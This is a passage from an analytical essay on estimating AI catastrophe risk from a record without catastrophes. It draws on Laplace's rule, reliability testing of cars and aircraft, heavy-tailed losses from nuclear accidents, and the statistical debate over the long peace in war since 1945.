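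Sevilla and Erdil (2022) point out in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that the answer depends on the unit of time. Someone who counts 48 quiet months instead of four quiet years gets a chance of about 20 per cent for the next twelve months. The gap is wider before any observations, when the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe in the first year if it is applied to years. It gives 92 per cent if it is applied to months, because it then assumes a 50 per cent chance in the first month.

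Their remedy is to treat time as continuous. If nothing has happened in T years, the chance that nothing will happen in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^(−1)

After four quiet years, this formula gives an 80 per cent chance of a quiet fifth year and a 50 per cent chance of four more quiet years. The software-reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (1993) had reached the same formula in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by assuming that all rates were equally likely before any observations.

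The estimate of a 20 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe next year comes mostly from the starting assumption. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule performs especially badly when the observation period has been short and there is reason to expect a long wait before the event. The LessWrong essay *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* illustrates this with nuclear war. Applied from the start of 1950, when two countries had nuclear weapons for the first time, Laplace's rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war within the year.

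The essay proposes replacing 1/(n + 2) with 1/(n + M + 2), with M chosen to make the chance in the first year reasonable. If that chance was 10 per cent, M is 8, and after four quiet years the chance falls to 1/14, or 7.1 per cent. If it was 1 per cent, M is 98, and after the same four years the chance falls to 0.96 per cent. For nuclear war, the essay suggests estimating the first-year chance from how often the two most powerful countries have gone to war in the past. A comparable history is harder to find for AI.

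Many other formulas exist. The engineer Raymond Freeman found 13 ways to assign a frequency to something that has never happened, according to *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened*, a blog post about his 2011 article. We can't tell from an empty record which one to use, so we have to choose based on what else we know about the danger.

### The same limit in safety engineering

Engineers who certify cars and aircraft have long faced the same problem. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the probability of getting through one mile without a death and C is the required confidence, the number of miles is

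n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

By the rule of three, 95 per cent confidence requires about 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for components, which would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles. The same standard would lower the limit for AI catastrophes after four years from 0.75 to 0.17 a year, but it would be wrong much more often.

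Testing takes the least time if the cars drive perfectly. Measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test-driving alone.

Aerospace researchers had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier. Ladkin (2025) complained in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that the RAND work cited neither of its two predecessors. One was the 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini, which began with the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure. But someone with no prior opinion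 would need to watch a system run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failure just to give it an even chance of lasting another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini then considered a more modest claim. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an assessor concludes that it has an even chance of running for another million. They argue that the assessor must already have believed in the program before the test, giving it a 46 per cent chance of lasting a million hours. The test raised that estimate by only four percentage points.

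A test is informative for people who thought the system might well fail it. An assessor might give a program a 50 per cent chance of failing within its first 1,000 hours and a 25 per cent chance of lasting a million. If the program survives a 1,000-hour test, the assessor's estimated chance of it lasting a million hours doubles to 50 per cent, because the test has ruled out early failure, which had half the probability.

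In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that their basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made far more simulated tests possible, but then other doubts became more important, such as whether the testing equipment would recognise a failure. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since that depends on the system and the available evidence. Their conclusion remains standard for rare disasters. For example, *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on machine-learning components in safety-relevant systems, describes proof by mileage alone as impractical.

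### What justified confidence can add

If testing alone is too slow, assessors also need other evidence. *Conservative Bayesian inference* lets them use it without inventing a complete prior. They state only what they can defend, for example 90 per cent confidence that a car's death rate is at or below some very low target. The method then finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the most pessimistic answer.

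Zhao and colleagues applied it to the RAND calculation, which requires 275 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. If prior evidence makes an assessor 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, the assessor needs only 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the evidence supports only 10 per cent initial confidence, the assessor needs 476 million, so the RAND figure is too low.

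The same formula works for years. If someone could justify 90 per cent confidence that AI catastrophes happen at most once a millennium, four quiet years would raise their confidence that the rate is below 0.1 a year to at least 93 per cent. It would take about seven and a half quiet years to reach 95 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.01 a year would take 83 quiet years.

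Almost all of this confidence comes from the first 90 per cent, so the basis for that figure matters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that for cars it could be simple backup systems that bring the vehicle to a safe stop, which engineers can check by conventional methods. They point out that nobody can yet prove that the machine-learning parts are designed correctly. It is much harder to build a simple backup for an AI model that answers questions on every subject.

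Companies also keep replacing the system under test. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death before its maker updates the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80 per cent it needs about 170 million, which is more than the original car needed, because the assessor no longer has direct grounds for confidence in the version on the road. AI companies release new models several times a year, so most of the evidence from the four quiet years comes from models that few people still use. How much that evidence should lower an estimate of the risk from the latest models depends on how sure we are that they are no more dangerous than the older ones.

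### A billion users and a single event

Four years is a short record, but for some harms, use by a billion people makes up for it. If people used AI a billion times a day, and each use had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a harm too obvious to miss, about one such harm would occur each day, and a month without any would be almost impossible. Heavy use can therefore reveal very small risks, as long as each use is a separate test.

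Counting uses instead of years doesn't tighten the limit on catastrophes. At a billion uses a day, four years contain about 1.46 trillion uses. If none causes a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2 in a trillion on the chance per use. This is the same limit as 0.75 a year in different units, although it sounds far more reassuring. Multiplying the limit per use by the 365 billion uses in a year gives 0.75 again. If use doubled and the risk per use stayed the same, the yearly limit would rise to 1.5.

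The billion users are also not independent tests, because many use the same few models. A hidden defect in one model could cause no harm until an attacker found a way to exploit it, and could then affect every user at once. If attackers had a 2 per cent chance of finding a way each year, the chance of four quiet years would be 92 per cent, whether the model had a thousand users or a billion.

For other dangers, the relevant tests are even rarer. If AI helped 20 groups in serious attempts to cause a pandemic and all of them failed, the record would be compatible with a success rate of up to 14 per cent per attempt. If nobody has tried, the record provides no evidence of how likely an attempt would be to succeed.

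Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied how an assessor's confidence changes when the assessor suspects that tests are not independent. Their model includes the probability that a run fails and the probability that a failure is followed by another. In one example, the assessor starts 75 per cent confident that a program fails at most once in 100,000 runs and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the runs are independent, each success raises confidence. If the assessor has any suspicion that failures cluster, confidence under the most pessimistic analysis rises at first and then falls, even though the program never fails.

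The reason for this counterintuitive result is that a program with an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of failing on each run would almost certainly fail at least once in a million runs. A million perfect runs therefore begin to suggest another explanation, such as that the tests were all of the same easy kind or that the testers could not detect failures. If so, the successes are weak evidence of what will happen when conditions change.

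The exception is a system that may have no faults at all, for which confidence stops rising but doesn't collapse. If an assessor is 70 per cent sure that a system is perfect and gives a 10 per cent chance that its failures cluster, confidence under the most pessimistic analysis levels off at about 87.5 per cent. Another billion successful runs would not raise it, so the assessor would need a different kind of evidence, such as tests under new conditions.

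More detailed records would also help. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides when a self-driving car should intervene to avoid danger. It can intervene needlessly or miss a real hazard, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't distinguish the two. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Logs of chatbot use that rely on users' complaints have a similar weakness, because someone who got help with a weapon would not complain.

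In a method called confidence bootstrapping, a company puts a few vehicles on the road and adds more as the safe miles accumulate. The early risk stays small because few cars are exposed to it. This works well for crashes because their number grows with the fleet, but it offers less protection against a danger that needs only one copy of an AI model and one person determined to misuse it.

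## What do heavy tails change?

Even if harm from AI has a heavy tail, years without a catastrophe are evidence about how often events above a fixed threshold happen. The upper limit of 0.75 catastrophes a year after four quiet years comes from counting events that kill at least 1,000 people. The calculation doesn't use how many more than 1,000 they would kill, so the limit is the same whether a typical catastrophe would kill 1,500 people or a million. A heavy tail matters for estimating expected harm, or the chance of an event much larger than the threshold.

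### Equal frequency, unequal harm

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the *Pareto distribution*, in which a power law holds for all events above some minimum size m:

P(severity > x) = (m/x)^a

The average severity is m × a/(a − 1) if the tail index a is above 1. Otherwise it is infinite, unless severity has a cap. Suppose that AI catastrophes follow a Pareto distribution that starts at 1,000 deaths and stops at 8 billion, roughly everyone alive. After four quiet years, the limit of 0.75 a year then has these consequences:

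| Tail index | Average deaths per catastrophe | Upper limit on expected deaths per year | Upper limit on catastrophes that kill over a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 | 1,100 | one in 1.3 billion years |
| 1.2 | 5,750 | 4,300 | one in 5,300 years |
| 0.55 | 1.6 million | 1.2 million | one in 60 years |

The run of years without catastrophe is the same in every row, but the limit on expected deaths is a thousand times higher in the last row than in the first. The difference comes entirely from the tail index, which we cannot estimate from a record with no catastrophes.

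A heavy tail also concentrates the harm in a few events. In a Pareto distribution without a cap, the worst fraction p of events accounts for a share p^(1−1/a) of the expected harm, where a is the tail index. The worst 1 per cent of events account for about 5 per cent of the expected harm when the index is 3, and about 46 per cent when it is 1.2.

### Why the average of a record is usually too low

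A record of 100 events has a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of containing none from the worst 1 per cent. If the tail index is 1.2, the average severity in a record that misses those events will typically be little more than half the true average.

A record can also make the danger look too large, but this happens less often. Suppose that 99 per cent of accidents cost $1 million and the rest cost $100 million, so that the true average is $1.99 million. A record of 50 accidents has a 61 per cent chance of containing no expensive one, and its average is then $1 million. If it contains one, the average is $2.98 million. Over many such records the errors cancel out, but most of them make the danger look too small. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who studied this problem in data on war, use the term "shadow mean" for the average implied by the whole distribution, including events too rare to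 have appeared yet.

### When missing giants are evidence

A record without giant events can still be evidence against a very heavy tail. Among 100 recorded events from a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.53, about 2.6 should be at least 1,000 times the minimum size, and the chance of seeing none that large is 7 per cent. With an index of 1.5, the expected number is 0.003 and seeing none is almost certain. For someone who began with even odds between the two, a record with no events that large lowers the probability of the heavier tail, the one with an index of 0.53, from 50 to 7 per cent.

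The same record provides almost no evidence about milder differences. With an index of 1.2, the expected number of such giant events is only 0.025, so their absence barely distinguishes 1.2 from 3. Medium-sized events distinguish the two better. Among 100 events, about six should be at least ten times the minimum size if the index is 1.2, but only 0.1 if it is 3.

The argument works for AI only if we have a reasonably complete list of events that come from one process. If the list had 30 fatal incidents instead of 100, there would be a 46 per cent chance that none killed at least 1,000 times the minimum, even with an index of 0.53. A suicide after conversations with a chatbot and an engineered pandemic hardly belong to one process, so a long list of such suicides would be poor evidence about engineered pandemics.

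### What nuclear accidents cost

Civil nuclear power has a better record to study than AI, because researchers have estimated the dollar costs of decades of accidents. They can also compare that record with independent predictions from *probabilistic safety assessment*, in which engineers list the failures that could start an accident, trace the chains of events that could follow and combine their probabilities.

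*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared a standard engineering curve with 99 nuclear events that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. The losses followed a power law with a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1, and losses above $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as the curve implied. A cautious engineering estimate implied about one case of reactor core damage, but there had been three, or five if Fukushima's three reactors are counted separately. The estimate also implied 0.1 large releases of radioactivity, and there had been two to four.

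They explain the gap with a simple model of a cascade. An accident that has reached one level of severity goes on to the next with probability β, and each step multiplies the additional damage by Λ. To grow x-fold, an accident needs about ln x / ln Λ steps, and the chance of getting that far is β raised to that number. This produces a power law with the tail index

a = |ln β| / ln Λ

The model matches the engineering curve when β is 0.90 and Λ is 1.05, which gives a tail index of 2.2. It matches the actual losses when β is 0.95 and Λ is 1.10, which gives an index of 0.54. Engineers who set both values about 5 per cent too low would predict a finite average loss per accident, when the model that fits the actual losses has an infinite one. Such errors are easy to make because the assessments usually treat a reactor as a closed system and neglect an earthquake or flood that disables several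 at once. But Sornette and colleagues warn that their database is not reliable enough to support policy recommendations.

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette expanded the list to 174 events. Among accidents that cost at least $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, and such accidents became rarer per reactor. But the tail grew heavier, with an index of about 0.55. Fukushima cost about $166 billion, nearly 60 per cent of the total for all 174 events. Without it, the average loss drops from about $1.6 billion to $640 million.

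Almost 25 years passed between Chernobyl and Fukushima, and no accident in between cost as much as either. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that an accident at least as costly as Chernobyl happens about once every 40 years. At that rate, the chance of going 25 years without one is 54 per cent, so the gap was no sign that the danger of a very large accident had gone.

Later work narrowed the gap between engineers' estimates and experience, at least for the frequency of accidents. The historical rate of core damage is 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, but that includes old designs and practices. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) estimated the recent American rate from precursors, lesser events that go part of the way to core damage. It found that the rate had fallen about a hundredfold since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, to less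 than one per 10,000 reactor-years, close to what engineers now calculate. The engineers' models still missed 30 per cent of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010. The paper also still describes the costs of accidents as heavy-tailed. A lower rate of core damage makes the largest losses less frequent without making them smaller.

### Beyond the largest event on record

The nuclear record also shows why it is risky to extend a fitted curve to events larger than any yet seen. One problem is that there are few large events to fit it to. An estimated tail index a has a standard error of roughly a/√n, where n is the number of events. For the 59 accidents after 1980 that cost at least $20 million, the estimate is 0.55 plus or minus 0.07. When Wheatley and colleagues used only the five largest accidents, they got 0.4 plus or minus 0.19.

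A small error in the tail index produces a large error in the estimated frequency of extreme events. With an index of 0.7, about 0.8 per cent of events are at least 1,000 times the minimum size. The share is 3.2 per cent with an index of 0.5 and 0.2 per cent with 0.9, a 16-fold difference. Forecasts of the next accident at least as costly as Fukushima have changed accordingly. The 2015 paper gave an even chance of one within 50 years. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, a newsletter summary by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), lengthened this to between 65 and 150 years, with a standard error of about 50 per cent. Their *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, which covers 216 events, gives 60 to 150 years.

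A power law may also be the wrong curve. The main alternative is the *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Its tail is long, but it eventually falls faster than any power law, and its average is always finite. Wheatley and colleagues found that a single Pareto distribution fitted the whole nuclear record since 1946 badly, while a lognormal fitted about as well as two Pareto distributions joined at $800 million. These two curves give similar probabilities for an accident as costly as Fukushima, which makes up 0.16 per cent of accidents above $20 million on the lognormal and 0.22 per cent on the joined curve. For an accident ten times as costly, the joined curve gives four times the lognormal's probability, and for one a hundred times as costly, about 20 times. The record contains no accidents of that size, so it cannot show which curve is right.

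Every tail ends at some physical limit, and expected harm can depend heavily on where that limit is. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that the expected loss from nuclear accidents is about $1.5 billion a year if Fukushima was the worst accident possible, about $5.5 billion if an accident could be ten times as costly, and about $20 billion if it could be a hundred times as costly. An accident around a hundred times as costly as Fukushima is conceivable, because, as they point out, one that made New York or Zurich uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

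For AI, the cap on harm depends on the danger. A faulty update to a fleet of robotaxis can't kill more people than are in or near the cars, but no such limit is obvious for an engineered pandemic. Two people could agree on the tail index and on every event recorded so far, and still differ enormously about expected harm because only one of them believes that AI could cause human extinction.

The largest events may also come from a different mechanism than the rest. The radiation released in most nuclear accidents follows a power law, but four accidents (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the Soviet accident at Kyshtym) released at least 100 times as much as any other, forming a separate cluster instead of continuing the curve. Wheatley and colleagues call such events "dragon-kings" and suggest that beyond a certain point an accident runs out of control. The evidence is moderately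 strong for radiation (p = 0.04) and weaker for cost (p around 0.1). *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) considers whether an extremely heavy tail, with an index of 0.4, could explain the largest accidents without a separate mechanism, and concludes that they are dragon-kings. In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) found the same pattern in a much larger set of precursors, with a Pareto distribution and a separate runaway regime at the top.

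If that is right, a curve fitted to smaller accidents would underestimate the worst ones, however many smaller accidents went into it. It could also overestimate them, if emergency services or governments respond so forcefully to large accidents that few grow further.

### Is harm from AI heavy-tailed?

No list of AI losses, in deaths or dollars, is long enough to estimate a tail index, so the case for a heavy tail rests on mechanisms that might produce one. Researchers have measured parts of some of these mechanisms and only theorised about others.

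The argument with the most data behind it concerns shared AI models, which make a quiet run more likely but don't reduce the danger. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance per year of a failure costing $1 million. If the failures are independent, about ten companies fail in a typical year, at a total cost of about $10 million. If all the companies use one AI model that fails everywhere at once, each year has a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion loss and a 99 per cent chance of no loss. The expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases. But with the shared model there is a 96 per cent chance of four years without any loss, while with independent failures a loss is almost certain in the first year.

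*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that agents built on one model can all give the same wrong answer, and that their agreement then looks like confirmation. Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues examined programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

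Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a similar pattern in trading decisions. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and set aside the part of each model's trading that responded to a gap between an asset's price and its true value. They then measured how far the remaining parts moved together. If these have variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average over N models is

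σ²(1 − ρ)/N + σ²ρ

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, even an unlimited number of models would have reduced the variance only from 0.021 to 0.010. More capable models were more strongly correlated, and whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference. The 21 pairs compared all come from the same seven models, so the trend is less certain than it would be with 21 independent observations.

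Ross and colleagues then simulated a market. With ordinary news, AI traders kept the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did. The researchers next used the same false commentary to tell every AI trader that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and that traders should use a lower figure. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. This is good evidence that errors can be correlated across models, but it doesn't measure the tail, because the researchers chose the size of the falsehood and told every trader to act on it. Correlation can turn many small losses into one large loss, but it produces a power law only if the clusters of losses come in all sizes, and nobody has measured their sizes outside the laboratory.

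The argument from thresholds is theoretical. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models a system that stays safe until some quantity, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks, passes a critical value. The system then jumps to a different state, and the losses can follow a Pareto-like distribution, depending on the assumptions. In the main example, the jump grows with the square root of the distance beyond the threshold, so if the loss is the square of the jump, it is proportional to that distance. The losses then have a heavy tail only if the underlying quantity already has one, so a quantity that follows a bell curve produces losses with a thin tail. Perrier also notes that there is little empirical data on AI risk.

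Perrier's *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) explicitly assumes a heavy tail. One example starts with data on conventional warehouse robots and supposes that AI replaces the robots. With a small probability ε, the model draws the outcome from a heavy-tailed distribution instead, and experts choose both ε and the heaviness of the tail. This is a sensible way to explore what a heavy tail would imply, and later data could correct the experts' choices. Until then, the model's results are not evidence that the tail is heavy.

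Whether AI losses are heavy-tailed matters to insurers, because one enormous claim could exceed everything they collect in premiums. Trout and colleagues argue that these losses "could become heavy-tailed" if companies make little effort to control the largest risks. They point to the market's dependence on three suppliers and to errors that cascade between AI agents. Such a cascade could work like the nuclear one, but they do not estimate how often an agent's error spreads or how much the damage grows when it does. They estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent between 2023 and 2025, although they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Such a fall should not reassure us much, because nuclear accidents also became rarer and typically cheaper while the tail grew heavier.

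The most direct data on severity concern wrong answers, not real harm. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested 21 openly available models on 10,000 questions each and used other AI models to grade the errors from 0 to 4, where the top grades mean confident fabrication. Models with the same error rate could differ considerably in how many of their errors were severe. A pure power law was not the best fit for any of the 21 models. This does not rule out heavy-tailed harm, because the scale has a maximum and its grades don't correspond to fixed numbers of deaths or dollars. MIT's severity grades for incidents have the same limits.

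Wang also tested extrapolation by using each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. The ratio of severe to minor errors was about the same on easy and hard questions, but errors of every severity were more common on hard ones. Someone who uses AI's record on routine tasks to estimate the risk of difficult, high-stakes uses could also underestimate that risk, even with the right tail index.

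## Why might the peace since 1945 be no evidence of a safer world?

The record of AI outside war contains no catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen or how large they get. The record of war contains many, as well as a famous quiet period. The First and Second World Wars began 25 years apart, but the great powers have not fought each other since 1945, unless one counts the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea. The psychologist Steven Pinker used this *long peace* in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) as part of his argument that violence has declined. Several researchers have replied that the same eight decades could easily have occurred even if the danger of a great war had never changed.

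### Richardson's model

The argument starts from the work of the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, who studied wars between states from 1820 to 1945. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset sets out the resulting model in a book chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). In the model, new wars begin at random at a constant average rate, as in a Poisson process, and their sizes follow a power law. The model is stationary, meaning that neither the rate nor the distribution of sizes changes over time.

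The two rules together determine how often very large wars happen. If wars begin at a rate of λ a year and each kills at least m people, then wars that kill more than x people begin at a rate of

λ × (m/x)^a

where a is the tail index. Suppose a war begins every two years on average, the minimum is 1,000 deaths and the tail index is 0.5. Wars that kill more than a million people then come once in 63 years on average, and a third of all 70-year periods contain none. Someone living in such a period would see many small wars and no giant ones, and might conclude that humanity had learned its lesson.

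Clauset shows how misleading such a series can be by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring people in random order would record long runs of tiny heights before a giant sharply raised the average.

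A single power law also implies that catastrophic wars are not a different kind of event from small ones, as *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* notes in its account of Richardson. Nuclear accidents would be different if the largest ones really do come from a separate runaway process.

Not everyone accepts that conflicts begin at a constant rate. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* reports that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law too, with bursts of conflict separated by long lulls. With gaps like these, the chance of a new conflict falls the longer a lull lasts, even though the underlying process stays the same. A long lull could then mean that danger is temporarily low without meaning that the world has become permanently safer.

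### Two thousand years of death tolls

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) compiles the longest record in this debate, covering 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They range from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans to the war against Islamic State. Most are wars between or within states, but the list also includes mass killings under Stalin and Mao.

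Many of the death tolls are guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb therefore repeated their analysis many times, each time drawing every toll at random from a range. This barely changed their estimate of how heavy the tail is. They also analysed 100,000 versions of the data that each left out up to a tenth of the larger conflicts, and more than 99 per cent of these versions gave an estimate that implies an infinite mean.

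To compare wars across centuries, Cirillo and Taleb also scaled each death toll to the world population of 2015. The middle estimate for the An Lushan rebellion, 13 million deaths, becomes about 390 million, and the Second World War's 73 million becomes about 230 million. This scaling makes ancient wars look worse, and they used it partly to show that their conclusions still held when it was included.

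To take account of the cap on deaths, Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale of severity before fitting a curve. If Y is a war's scaled death toll, L is the smallest toll they include and H is the world population of 7.2 billion, the stretched value is

φ(Y) = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

A war that killed 1 per cent of humanity, or 72 million people, keeps almost exactly its original size. One that killed half of humanity goes from 3.6 billion to about 5 billion, and one that killed 99 per cent goes to about 33 billion. The stretched scale has no upper limit, so standard methods for heavy tails work on it. Analysts can then convert the results back into death tolls within the cap.

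The curve they fitted is the *generalised Pareto distribution*, which approximates the tail of a wide range of distributions above a high enough threshold. The chance that a war exceeds the threshold by more than w is

P(excess > w) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. For large excesses, the distribution is a power law with tail index 1/ξ. For the unscaled tolls of the 331 conflicts that killed more than 25,000 people, the estimated ξ was 1.50, which gives a tail index of 0.67. For scaled and stretched tolls above 145,000, it was 1.59, which gives a tail index of 0.63.

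Restoring the cap then gives the shadow mean, which allows for wars too rare to have appeared in the record. Recorded conflicts above 145,000 scaled deaths killed 17.7 million people on average, but the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about twice as high. The ratio ranges from 1.85 to 2.88 depending on the threshold. No war on the list killed more than about 19 per cent of humanity, so the shadow mean assumes that the curve holds well beyond that point. It also estimates only how deadly wars are on average, so it can't show whether they have become rarer.

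Conflicts that killed more than 5 million people, without adjusting deaths for population size, began 93 years apart on average. The gaps were very uneven, differing from that average by a mean of 114 years. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that sixty years without such a conflict cannot establish a decline. If these conflicts began at a constant rate of one per 93 years, the chance of 70 years without one would be e^(−70/93), or 47 per cent, which supports their conclusion.

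However, that check depends heavily on the baseline rate. For most of the two millennia fewer than 500 million people were alive, so a war that killed 5 million was much harder to wage. If the rate had risen to one such war every 20 years by the early twentieth century, the chance of 70 years without one would have been only 3 per cent. Scaling death tolls for population shortens the average gap to 35 years, which would put the chance at 13 per cent. But 5 million deaths in 2015 correspond to about 1.8 million in 1950, and common estimates of the Korean War's toll are higher than that, so on the scaled measure there was such a war after 1945.

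Cirillo and Taleb also tested whether conflicts have begun at a steady rate since 1500, a period that contains 504 of the 565 conflicts. The gaps between conflicts looked like those of a Poisson process, and the number of conflicts did not differ significantly between intervals. These results support an unchanging world less than they seem to, because historians have probably missed more conflicts from the sixteenth century than from the twentieth. If so, a steady number of recorded conflicts would mean that the true number had fallen.

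### Replaying two centuries of war

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Clauset used a shorter but more uniform record. The Correlates of War project lists 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. The record leaves out civilian deaths, for which estimates are less reliable, and Clauset left out civil wars, which have different causes. A new war began every 1.91 years on average.

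These data support both of Richardson's claims. The sizes of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law with an exponent of 1.53, give or take 0.07. This exponent describes how common wars of a given size are. The tail index, which describes how common wars above a given size are, is always one lower, here 0.53. The times between wars are also consistent with wars starting at a constant rate.

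Clauset then asked whether the period since the Second World War stands out. He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, which means at least 26,625 battle deaths:

| Period in which wars began | Large wars | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars were thus half as frequent after 1939 as before. To see whether chance could explain this, Clauset simulated alternative histories. Each kept the real starting years of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes. The Second World War's toll might be assigned to a minor border war of the 1850s, to two wars, or to none. In these histories, a war in 1990 is as likely to be large as a war in 1850.

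A lull like the long peace, with five or fewer large wars in at least 64 years, appeared in 62 per cent of the simulations, and a burst like that of 1914 to 1939, with ten or more in at most 27 years, appeared in 11 per cent. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes Clauset as saying that the quiet has so far only "balanced the books" after the earlier violence.

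Such a lull has a 62 per cent chance of occurring somewhere in a simulated history, but a much lower chance of occurring in the last 64 years. If the 24 large wars had begun at random times over the whole 181 years, there would be only about a 10 per cent chance that five or fewer began after 1939. Someone who predicted in 1945 that nuclear weapons would keep the peace could fairly use the lower figure, but anyone who noticed the lull afterwards, and would have been just as impressed by one in the nineteenth century, should use the higher. Both figures are above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

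Clauset also calculated how long the lull would have to last to become statistically significant. He extended the simulations beyond 2003 and assumed that real large wars would keep starting every 12.8 years. The real total would fall below 95 per cent of the simulated totals only after another 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, that would happen only a few decades sooner.

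These results depend on counting wars and deaths in absolute numbers. Many researchers who find a decline divide by population or by the number of pairs of countries that could fight. Clauset objects that both have grown so much that dividing by them produces a decline almost automatically. Dividing deaths by world population also assumes that a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled. But using absolute numbers assumes that a world of eight billion people should have no more war deaths than a world of one billion, and neither assumption is obviously right.

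Extending the model far beyond the data produces strange results. In the Nautilus interview *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset discusses a war with a billion battle deaths, about 60 times the toll of the Second World War. The model gives a median wait of 1,339 years for such a war, and a 5 per cent chance of one within 400 years. Clauset uses these estimates to probe the model, not as a forecast. Because people have fought for much longer than the median wait without such a war, he infers that the rules of war must have changed at some point in human history. A simpler explanation is that the world had fewer than a billion people until about 1800.

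### Starting wars and enlarging them

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller wanted Pinker to be right, but concluded in *Only the Dead* (2019) that the data gave little support to a general decline of war. He separated questions that people often merge, such as how often states start fighting, how readily wars grow, and how deadly they are. If wars became half as common but ten times as large, the world would be more dangerous.

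To measure how often conflict breaks out, Braumoeller divided the number of times states began to fight by the number of pairs of states that could realistically have fought. He told 80,000 Hours, a research group and podcast, that there are too few full wars to learn much from, so he relied mainly on smaller clashes. He first counted any use of force. Pinker objected that a warship firing missiles at a country unable to respond might have no chance of starting a war, so Braumoeller restricted the count to clashes in which the other side fought back.

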